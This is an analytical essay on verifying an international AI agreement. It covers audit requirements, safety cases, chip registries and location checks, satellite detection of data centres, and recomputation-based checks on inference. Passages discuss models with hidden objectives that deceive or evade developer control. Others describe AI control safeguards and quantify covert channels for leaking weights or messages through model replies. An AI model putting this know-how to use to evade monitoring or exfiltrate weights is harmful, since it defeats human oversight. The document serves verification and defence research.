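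California's SB 53 requires neither an outside audit before launch nor a kill switch. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Those auditors would have assessed whether a developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, which is a claim about process. The earlier version would not have required anyone to look for hidden objectives.

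Seth and Sankarapu also list the absence of hidden objectives among the claims that SB 53 requires, but the law never mentions hidden objectives. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries of the assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. One of these risks is that a model evades its developer's control, and assessing it comes close to making a claim about the model's disposition. The law mainly treats deception as an incident to report after a model has deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer could comply by publishing an honest summary that leaves open whether its model has hidden objectives.

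The red cell for SB 53 therefore partly reflects a requirement that California did not set. The law mostly requires process claims, and GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents this as deliberate. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify what the companies claim. Those bodies still have much to check after disclosure, because a company can publish an assessment in good faith and be wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise considers that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

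### How much do behavioural tests leave out?

Behavioural tests are enough to check many claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept them for checking bias, robustness and the presence of an ability, and they regard the voluntary evaluations that developers already permit as a public good. Most of what clause 2 requires can be checked this way.

States could also avoid some claims about disposition. AI control researchers design safeguards that limit the damage a model can do whether or not it has bad aims. Seth and Sankarapu object that this protection lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. That is true, but B could test a safeguard by attacking it, whereas nobody knows how to test in the same way for the absence of a hidden objective.

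Interpretability cannot yet replace behavioural tests. Models can represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, a method for separating these concepts, disappointed researchers by doing worse than simple probes on practical tasks. Google DeepMind has since moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Even a probe that gives consistent readings may be detecting something that doesn't affect the model's decisions.

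Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose a voluntary pilot. A developer would support a claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see which ones the behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum results in advance. A verifier would then repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, even if it could not reproduce the developer's results.

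The simpler parts could run today on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full version is not yet practical for models with more than about 400 billion. The pilot also covers less than the problem that motivates it. Testers can use a prepared set of cases to decide its example claim, that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden objective can't be decided this way, so a successful pilot would leave it unproved.

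Regulators in other industries often accept documented procedures because absolute proof is unattainable, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that the audit gap may be partly deliberate for this reason. This defence is stronger within a country than between rival states, because a domestic regulator that doubts a company's paperwork can demand more documents or go to court, while state B can do neither to a developer in state A.

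### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The developer states a claim, presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. MIRI notes that requirements for safety cases are common in the airline, oil and gas, and medical device industries.

Suppose a developer in A claims that its model, with its filters switched on, will not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It might argue that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and that the filters would block requests for the rest. The evidence for the first part comes from experts who questioned the unfiltered model, and the evidence for the second comes from 3,000 trials in which the filters never failed. B's specialists can then challenge a particular step. Perhaps the experts had only two days, or nobody tested the filters in any language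 but English.

Setting out the argument also makes it easier to see how doubts combine. If the conclusion requires three independent premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 86 per cent. Backup safeguards reduce the overall risk. If either of two independent safeguards would be enough and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1 per cent. As with repeated inspections, this holds only if the safeguards are independent, and B should expect A's developer to be optimistic about their independence.

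Seth and Sankarapu doubt that safety cases will work as well for AI as they have in aviation. Engineers understand comparatively well how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions in which planes operate. Frontier models have no comparable limits, so a safety case may omit the failure that matters most. How far B could rely on a safety case would also depend on its assurance level, meaning how deeply an independent auditor had checked it.

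### Rewriting clause 2

In a paper the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026, Shih and colleagues examine how policy goals for AI can become "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three complementary approaches to verifying such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both the United States and China accept will take more research, testing and work with governments and companies.

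A and B have good reason to start with the goal, because if they started with the methods they already had, they would probably write an agreement about whatever was easiest to measure. Easy measures, such as pretraining loss, can be poor indicators of danger. A and B would need several methods in any case, because even perfect proof that A served the tested model would not show what the model can do.

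Clause 2, which requires agreed tests before the release of a model above the danger line, has two faults that no inspector could fix. A cannot know whether a model is above the line without testing it, so the clause requires tests only for models that have, in effect, already had them. It also does not require any particular result, so A could run the tests, get an alarming score and release the model anyway. A checkable version might read:

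1. Every model from a training run that clause 1 covers goes through the agreed tests before release, as does any later version with more than an agreed amount of further training (quantity).
2. The weights and filters that the testers examined match the fingerprints that the developer's state sent to the other state before testing began (identity).
3. The testers ran every task on the agreed list, with the agreed tools, number of attempts and hours of elicitation, and the sealed log contains every attempt (process).
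4. With its filters off, the model scored below the agreed line on every task (ability).
5. If it did not, then with its filters on it gave forbidden help in none of at least 3,000 independent attempts, which covered an agreed mix of languages, conversation lengths and tools (ability, with safeguards).
6. The other state received the results at least 30 days before release (process).

A and B would still have to choose the tasks and the line, and run the tests the same way. But evidence could now refute each sentence. No test could confirm that the model is incapable of harm, so the fourth and fifth sentences cover only what happened under stated conditions.

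The new clause contains no claim about disposition. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants public evaluations to show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. A and B could attach a statement of what remains unmeasured to every test result, with hidden objectives listed first.

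## Counting chips and finding data centres

The new clause 2 applies only to models from training runs that clause 1 covers, so A could escape every test by hiding the run. B can search for a hidden run without seeing any computation, because frontier training takes thousands of chips that somebody made and sold, and the building that houses them needs power and cooling.

The number of chips is

chips = operations / (peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × running time)

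Assuming again that H100s run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, A would need about 32,000 of them to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. If A took a year, it would need only about 7,900. The site could then be smaller, but B would have longer to find it.

### Ten methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, grouped by whose cooperation the verifier needs.

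| Method | What B could learn | Whose cooperation B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Which buildings have the cooling and heat of a large data centre | Nobody's |
| Whistleblowers | Which sites and projects insiders know about | Nobody's in A's government |
| Energy monitoring | Where power use is unexplained | Nobody's, unless B wants meters on A's grid |
| Customs data | Whether chip imports exceed what declared sites need | Nobody's in A's government |
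| Financial intelligence | Who is making large payments for AI hardware | Nobody's in A's government |
| Data centre inspections | How large a site is and whether its hardware follows the rules | A's |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes, and of what kind | The state that hosts the factory |
| Developer inspections | What staff, training records and perhaps code reveal | A's |
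| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | The chip makers' |
| Chip-based reporting | Whether a chip is doing something prohibited | The chip makers' |

States could use the first five without waiting for a treaty, because they count as national technical means. States also have long experience with most of them. The IAEA compares what states declare with satellite images. Through its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks the buyers of American arms before and after shipment. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy use to check for exaggeration, and B could similarly compare A's declared computing with its power use.

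These precedents show that the techniques work on missiles, money and economic statistics. For AI, Wasil and colleagues claim only that the techniques could plausibly find large facilities, and they warn that coarse energy readings may miss smaller ones. The two methods that depend on changes to the chips need more research. An inspection of a data centre would probably reveal an unauthorised training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

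The ten methods did not come from a systematic search, and the paper does not settle what should happen after a violation is discovered. It also gives B little help with how a site's size affects detection. Satellites that can find a site with 100,000 chips may miss one with 1,000.

### Following chips from the factory

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) focuses mainly on the size of computing capacity. It starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Inspectors must therefore prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring every new chip into a monitored site, and find existing undeclared chips.

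They sorted the policies in eight published proposals under these three tasks. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Two contain no policies for finding hidden sites.

A registry would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Few companies would have to take part. TSMC dominates both the manufacture and packaging of frontier AI chips, three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The parties would by default refuse transfers outside the system, and they would halt production at any factory they could not track.

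Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask A to produce those chips, instead of checking every chip. Suppose A has registered a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them, enough for the run above. Inspectors would need 93 picks for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If A had moved only 5,000, they would need about 600. This works only if A cannot move chips between sites after learning which ones the inspectors want. Chips also fail and are scrapped, so one missing chip would not prove a violation.

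Koopmanschap and Barten expect a verification system to be technically sufficient for new chips today, because in the worst case the parties could stop production at the few factories that make them. They expect the same for chips at monitored sites, where inspectors could cut the power. Both conclusions assume political consent and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. The analysis also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which is most of what two states in an agreement would need to know.

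Chips sold before the agreement are harder to count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it looked only for large sites and matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific facilities. Of the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

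Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is loose, because a million H100s could finish the 10^26 run in three days. But if the registry covered every new chip, B would have to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began, and the hidden chips would age without being replaced.

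### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which usually lowers the limit to 1,000 kilometres. Congestion delays replies, so it can make a chip look farther away than it is but not nearer.

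Servers in several places can narrow the area where a chip could be. The reply also has to come from the right chip, so each chip needs a secret key that nobody can extract. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, and B could not tell whether A had hidden the chip or it had broken.

The main push for this technology comes from American efforts to stop smuggling to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and said the necessary technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry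 Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is one of three export-control measures in the House's defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the measures within days.

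The Act would not necessarily lead to pings. The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits", and gives it up to a year to impose one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that periodic visits need not be random, so a smuggler could clear the site before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection doesn't require it, since the sampling calculation above also fails if inspections are predictable.

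Even a strict version would do little for A and B. The committee's text covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so a rival would learn nothing from it about data centres in the United States. A treaty would also need to cover domestic chips and use servers that both states trusted.

### Searching for the building

To find chips that aren't in the registry, B has to look for the buildings that house them. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has to remove the same amount of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual in satellite images.

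At 1,000 chips, the site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment. Aircraft and drones capture more detail than satellites, but the equipment still looks ordinary, and A can close its airspace to these flights.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. They base this figure on one piece of open research, an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. The exact limit is uncertain because there were only four misses, the largest at 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

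Electricity records stop being useful at similar sizes. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. If B's analysts flagged 2 per cent of innocent sites, they would get about 27 false leads from 1,325 sites and 600 from 30,000. Other buildings, such as cryptocurrency mines, also have a heavy, steady load. The United States alone has at least 137 of these mines, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts.

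Informants and intercepted messages could expose a site that satellites miss, because they do not depend on spotting cooling equipment. But small sites are harder to find this way, because they employ fewer people and generate fewer permits, invoices and rumours.

All these figures describe sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state trying to hide a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 32,000-chip run falls within that range. B could make such a site risky for A to build, particularly by combining detection methods that fail for different reasons, but it could not assure its own government that none existed.

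### How better algorithms shrink the target

The search gets harder each year even if A builds nothing new. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many tests of AI models on a single scale to compare models over long periods. It estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate held, the run that needed 32,000 chips at signing would need about 5,400 a year later.

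| | At signing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for the same result | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Chips, running for 90 days | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| Power | 32 MW | 5.4 MW | 0.9 MW |

On these figures, the site would drop below the 10-megawatt line after about eight months, or sooner with newer chips that do more work per watt. The sixfold rate is an average across many abilities, and the computing power needed for a particular dangerous one might fall faster or more slowly. A secret project would also have to know the new methods, which leading developers may keep to themselves.

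Anthropic's figures suggest that the problem already exists. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, like McCandlish, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to the forum post by backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning. Extending the count beyond pretraining could close a loophole, but it would therefore not bring these models above the 10^26 threshold.

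Under clause 1, A could therefore train frontier models, declare nothing and still comply fully. Honest declarations also become harder to believe. Suppose A releases a strong model and truthfully says that training it took 8 × 10^25 operations. If B's analysts overestimate, as outsiders apparently tend to, and infer 3 × 10^26 from the model's performance, they will suspect A of cheating. Someone replying to backslashN also inferred that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

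None of this shows that compute has stopped mattering, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A compute threshold also has an advantage that is hard to replace, which is that it can be applied before training starts, when a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but has no model to test.

### Lower the line, or measure something else

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would offset about 15 months of change at the sixfold annual rate, after which A and B would have to cut the threshold by another factor of ten. A treaty could schedule the cuts in advance or let a technical committee set them, but each cut would bring in more developers and smaller sites. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,000 chips, and a site that size is already too small to identify by satellite.

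Proposals differ greatly on how much computing power should trigger restrictions. Of the eight in *How to Catch a GPU*, four would ban training above a threshold, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would also monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s. This would cover far more sites, but only if they could be found.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers and could favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) notes that the threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, weaken that comparison, because some frontier models evidently used less than a tenth of 10^27 operations.

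A second condition could spare small developers. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, combines a 10^25 line with spending of more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain this in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). Between states, the spending test would help with companies that publish accounts, but not with a secret government project, which would publish none.

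Anthropic would put less weight on any single number. It proposes testing what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing its successors, as well as placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories. The finished model matters because models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. In Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

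Some still defend pretraining loss as one measure among several. Kaplan considers it "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute", but warns that a laboratory could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, worries most about this weakness, because the measure is easy to sabotage if laboratories do not follow the spirit of the rules. Rival states would have good reason to expect such sabotage from each other's laboratories.

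Capability measures also come too late for clause 1, which requires notice before training begins, and B can apply them only to models it knows about. A and B could instead use a low compute threshold to decide which runs each state must declare, and test results to decide which models to restrict. The threshold could then be crude, because a state whose run crossed it would only have to give notice.

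### Limiting the total

A and B could also limit total computing power instead of trying to identify dangerous runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the total stock grew at that rate and algorithms improved sixfold a year, the capacity for training would grow by a factor of 15 a year, or 3.9 doublings. Freezing the stock would directly remove only 1.3 of those doublings. It might also slow the 2.6 that come from better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test new ones.

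A gentler version would limit how developers divide their computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company logs every hour that its chips work and labels the purpose. In the paper's example, research on new capabilities takes 66 per cent of the hours without a limit. With one, it takes 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent. The log covers all uses, so a developer could not escape the limit by moving work from one stage of training to another.

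The weak point is the labelling. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For an outsider, confirming the labels depends on checking what the chips compute. The scheme also assumes that the log covers all the company's chips, so it needs a registry of them.

### Many small sites, and models already trained

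Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which is why developers put them close together. Newer methods require less exchange, so A could spread the work over several places. The 32,000-chip run could occupy 32 sites of 1,000 chips, none of which would stand out from above. A limit on the whole run would still forbid this, but a limit on the size of each site would not.

Dispersal increases A's risk of discovery, because B could find any one of the sites. If each of the 32 sites had an independent 10 per cent chance of exposure, B would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. After a year of sixfold progress, A would need only six such sites, and B's chance would fall to 47 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the same methods could eventually allow training on consumer graphics chips, which their analysis excludes.

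Clause 1 has a larger gap, because it covers only training. A could finish a model before the agreement, or steal one, and then run it on a huge scale without starting a training run that it had to declare. Vladimir Nesov, in the thread that backslashN started, guesses that some recent Claude models use about 450 billion weights for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight, so each token would need about 9 × 10^11 operations. At 10 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could then produce about 110,000 tokens a second, enough for about 2,200 copies each writing 50 tokens a second. If those copies did cyber attacks or AI research, they would be dangerous, and satellites probably could not pick out the site running them.

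Some proposals deal with this by limiting operations per second, whatever the chips are doing. Two of the eight would ban sites above 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s at peak speed, and would require licences for sites from a hundredth of that size. Satellites can usually find sites large enough to be banned. Licensing would start at 100 or 1,000 chips, and B would depend on the registry and informants to find sites that small.

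A and B could therefore rewrite clause 1 so that each state declares its chips and data centres as well as its training runs, with a threshold that falls on an agreed schedule. B could start counting chips and data centres on the first day, and an undeclared site would be a violation whether it was training a model or running one. A might still refuse, because B would learn the addresses of A's most valuable computing sites.

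## Checking what a data centre computes without seeing its secrets

Even if state A declares every data centre, state B still has to find out what the chips inside are doing. B could read the traffic entering and leaving and inspect the weights loaded on the chips, but A would refuse because that would expose its users' conversations and its weights. Recomputation avoids this by having a sealed machine repeat a small random sample of A's computations and report to B only whether the results match.

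### Record, commit, challenge, recompute

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites engineers to find its mistakes, traces a user's request through such a system. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Network taps record the request and the reply. A tap copies whatever passes through a cable, and stock exchanges already use taps to monitor trading. A keeps the full recording.
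2. The tap sends B a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a digital fingerprint like those used to compare files of weights, and B cannot work backwards from it to the data. Once B has the hash, A cannot swap the recording for another without B noticing.
3. Later, B picks some hashes at random. A has to feed the matching recordings into the sealed machine, along with the model and settings that produced them.
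4. The machine confirms that the recordings fit the hashes, reruns the computation and reports a match or a mismatch.

A has to commit to its replies before it learns which ones B will check. Otherwise, it could use the approved model for those and another model for the rest. *If you can't trust then verify* describes thousands of challenges a day, which B could choose by tossing a coin.

The sealed machine is the hardest part to design, because it handles A's secrets and B relies on its answer. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust. According to Cankaya's system overview, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft therefore does not require A and B to trust the same hardware. A, B and a third party would each supply a small cluster. All three clusters would receive the same recordings, and no result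 would leave until their answers agreed. The clusters would stand inside A's data centre, cut off from other networks, and A would get a copy of every signal sent to B.

A check can fail in three ways. A may be unable to produce a recording that matches the hash, which counts as failing the challenge outright. The rerun may give a different result, because A lied about the settings, ran something else or had a technical fault. Or the clusters' results may differ from each other, in which case B learns only that they differ. The last two outcomes call for an investigation, and A and B would have to agree in advance how much more A must disclose at each stage.

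### How many pieces B has to check

If a fraction f of the pieces is false and B checks k of them at random, the chance that B finds at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of pieces that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 300,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total amount of traffic. Whether a site sends a million replies a day or a billion, 300 checks are about equally likely to catch a violation that affects 1 per cent of them. Fewer checks may be enough to deter A. In the earlier example, A gained 4 from undetected cheating and lost 6 when caught, so B needed a 40 per cent chance of detection. If 1 per cent of pieces are false, B needs 51 checks to reach that chance.

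Sampling is therefore good at catching anything that takes up a noticeable share of A's computing, such as an untested model that serves the public, but poor at catching a few important requests, such as questions from military planners to an untested model. If one piece could contain a week of computing and another a one-word reply, a large violation might occupy very few pieces and escape the sample. The agreement should cap the size of a piece, or B should sample in proportion to the chip time each piece used.

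### Why the same computation gives different answers

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. AI chips do huge numbers of such sums in parallel. The order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together.

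A tiny difference can change one word of a model's reply, and the rest may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same input through the same software 1,000 times, always taking the model's most likely next token, and got 80 different replies.

An honest A would therefore fail a test that demanded identical replies without controlling these conditions. DiFR (divergence from reference) measures how large the differences are. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the two sides first fix the random numbers. The verifier then runs A's finished reply through a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one the copy would have picked. More than 98 per cent match exactly. The method scores each mismatch by how strongly the copy preferred its own choice, then compares the average score with the range that honest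 machines produce. Processing a finished reply also takes less chip time than writing it, since chips can often process three to five times as many tokens a second.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether DiFR could detect a model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. Over 300 tokens, the compressed model scored further from the reference than the declared model more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A variant that compares the model's internal activity needed only two tokens, but it cannot show that the model itself chose the text. Smaller changes are harder to detect. When the machines running the declared model included two types of chip, DiFR had trouble detecting a slight change in one model's randomness setting.

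Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers can often demand an exact match. In tests on rented Nvidia chips, results were identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same. The exceptions came from software for some compressed models, in which parallel sums finish in an unpredictable order. Apart from batch size, most of the conditions are fixed while a model is in service, so A would have to log only the batch size at each step.

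Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so B would not need to own the same chips as A. The program has reproduced a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights, which is tiny by frontier standards. Cankaya has not yet made it efficient.

Karvonen and colleagues still expect statistical checks to be necessary where companies use different equipment and software. Exact matching looks more attractive for A and B, because a treaty could require A to log its settings, which an ordinary customer can rarely demand.

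### Messages hidden in honest replies

Any tolerance for mismatches also gives A room to hide information in its replies. This matters for the design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the idea that a secret computation is of little use if A cannot get the results out of the building.

The design puts a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of the traffic, overwrites the parts of each packet's label that a sender can normally choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information. Both sides contribute to the random numbers used for overwriting, and each commits to its own before seeing the other's. B can use its own processor to calculate the hashes, because a passive glass splitter gives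 A a copy of everything the processor sends out. Instead of trusting each other's chips, both sides have to trust the splitter, which contains no electronics and is much easier to inspect.

Data could still leak, mainly through the replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token with DiFR-style checks. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and A controls every reply. Faked hardware failures could leak only about one kilobit a day. Exact reruns would prevent most of the leakage through replies.

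These figures are estimates, and the design has had little testing. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, but Cankaya and colleagues say that their setup still needs empirical validation. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The gateway does not limit what A can send into the building, and it is useless if data can leave the building by another route.

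### Work that stays inside the building

Rerunning A's declared work shows that the work was real, but the same chips may also have done undeclared work. Measuring the chips' power use is one way to look for it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work could go undetected by this method and measured the relevant quantities on Nvidia A100 chips.

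A meter measures energy, and the energy that an operation takes depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which A controls. If honest work could plausibly have used more energy than A's work did, A can spend the difference on something else:

hidden operations ≤ (spread in energy of declared work + spread in overhead) / energy per hidden operation

Suppose A declares 100 million operations, which could have used between 80 and 100 units of energy, and overhead such as cooling could vary by 5 units. Together, these ranges leave 25 units of energy use uncertain. If a million hidden operations use half a unit, A could hide 25 / 0.5 = 50 million of them, provided the chips had time to run them.

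The measurements showed that, in the worst case, a verifier using the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100 because chips process some number formats faster than others. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 41 per cent. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, and the rules restricted A in other ways, the bound on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent.

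If these shares held at a site with 32,000 H100s, 41 per cent would equal about 13,000 secret chips and 5.9 per cent about 1,900. Even 1,900 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations in about five months. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter. They studied only power, so other sensors might help.

B could also check a machine's memory by filling it with random data and asking for pieces of that data under a strict time limit. Correct answers within the limit would show that little room remained for a hidden model. Cankaya's system overview estimates that this check would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives.

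### From replies to training runs

A 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for checking training runs made recomputation prominent in discussions of AI treaties. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in their memory, and developers would keep detailed records of each training run. Inspectors would later retrieve fingerprints from a sample of chips, and developers would have to show that the recorded run led to those weights. Governments would track chips so that nobody could gather a large number that inspectors never saw.

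Most later plans keep this combination of records, commitments and samples. Shavit's plan relied on software inside the chip to take the snapshots, which requires trusting the chip. Taps instead record data on the cables, where each side can install its own equipment.

Recent systems make the reruns smaller. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides a model into blocks of layers, hashes the numbers that pass between blocks during training and reruns only the blocks and steps that a customer chooses. It was designed for customers who pay a company to adapt a model, not to withstand a rival state. *Training Witnesses* (2026) lets the verifier trust hashing steps that take little compute instead of trusting the training run, but the verifier needs the full initial state. Handing that over would be harmless if training started from random numbers, but if A were improving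 an existing frontier model, it would have to give B the weights.

Training is also harder to record, because the chips exchange far more data with one another than they send out of the building. In a comment on the draft, Cankaya suggests starting with checks on models in service and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

### What the alternatives require each side to trust

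Recomputation is one of several ways to get evidence from inside a data centre, and some of the others could replace parts of it.

| Method | What it can prove | Cost | Whom or what both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | That sampled results came from the declared model and settings | Taps, stored records and a small amount of spare computing | The wiring and the guards; each side can use its own chips |
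| Confidential computing | Which code and model a chip loaded | Low where chips have the feature, but it struggles with the largest models | The chip's designer and maker, and whoever manages the keys |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a stated computation gave a stated result | Very high per proof, manageable for a small sample | The mathematics and the proof software |
| New features in chips | How many operations a chip did, and perhaps of what kind | Years of design and replacement | The chip's designer and supply chain |
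| Tamper-evident enclosures | That nobody has opened the equipment | Installation and repeated inspection | The seals and the people who inspect them |
| Neutral data centre | The result of any agreed test on secret data | A jointly built and guarded site | The site's builders, guards and equipment |

Some chips already offer confidential computing, which means they encrypt the data they are working on and sign a statement of which code and model they loaded. Two parties can also use it to run tests on secret data and reveal only the score. But if the chip's designer is based in A, B has reason to doubt the signature. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also typically unsuitable for frontier models whose weights fill several terabytes.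 The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise doubts that the secrets would be safe from every state.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it, so the verifier's machines never have to handle that data. Karvonen and colleagues report that the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. They also repeat an extrapolation that a 2,000-token reply would require about 18 days for proving and 23 days for commitments.

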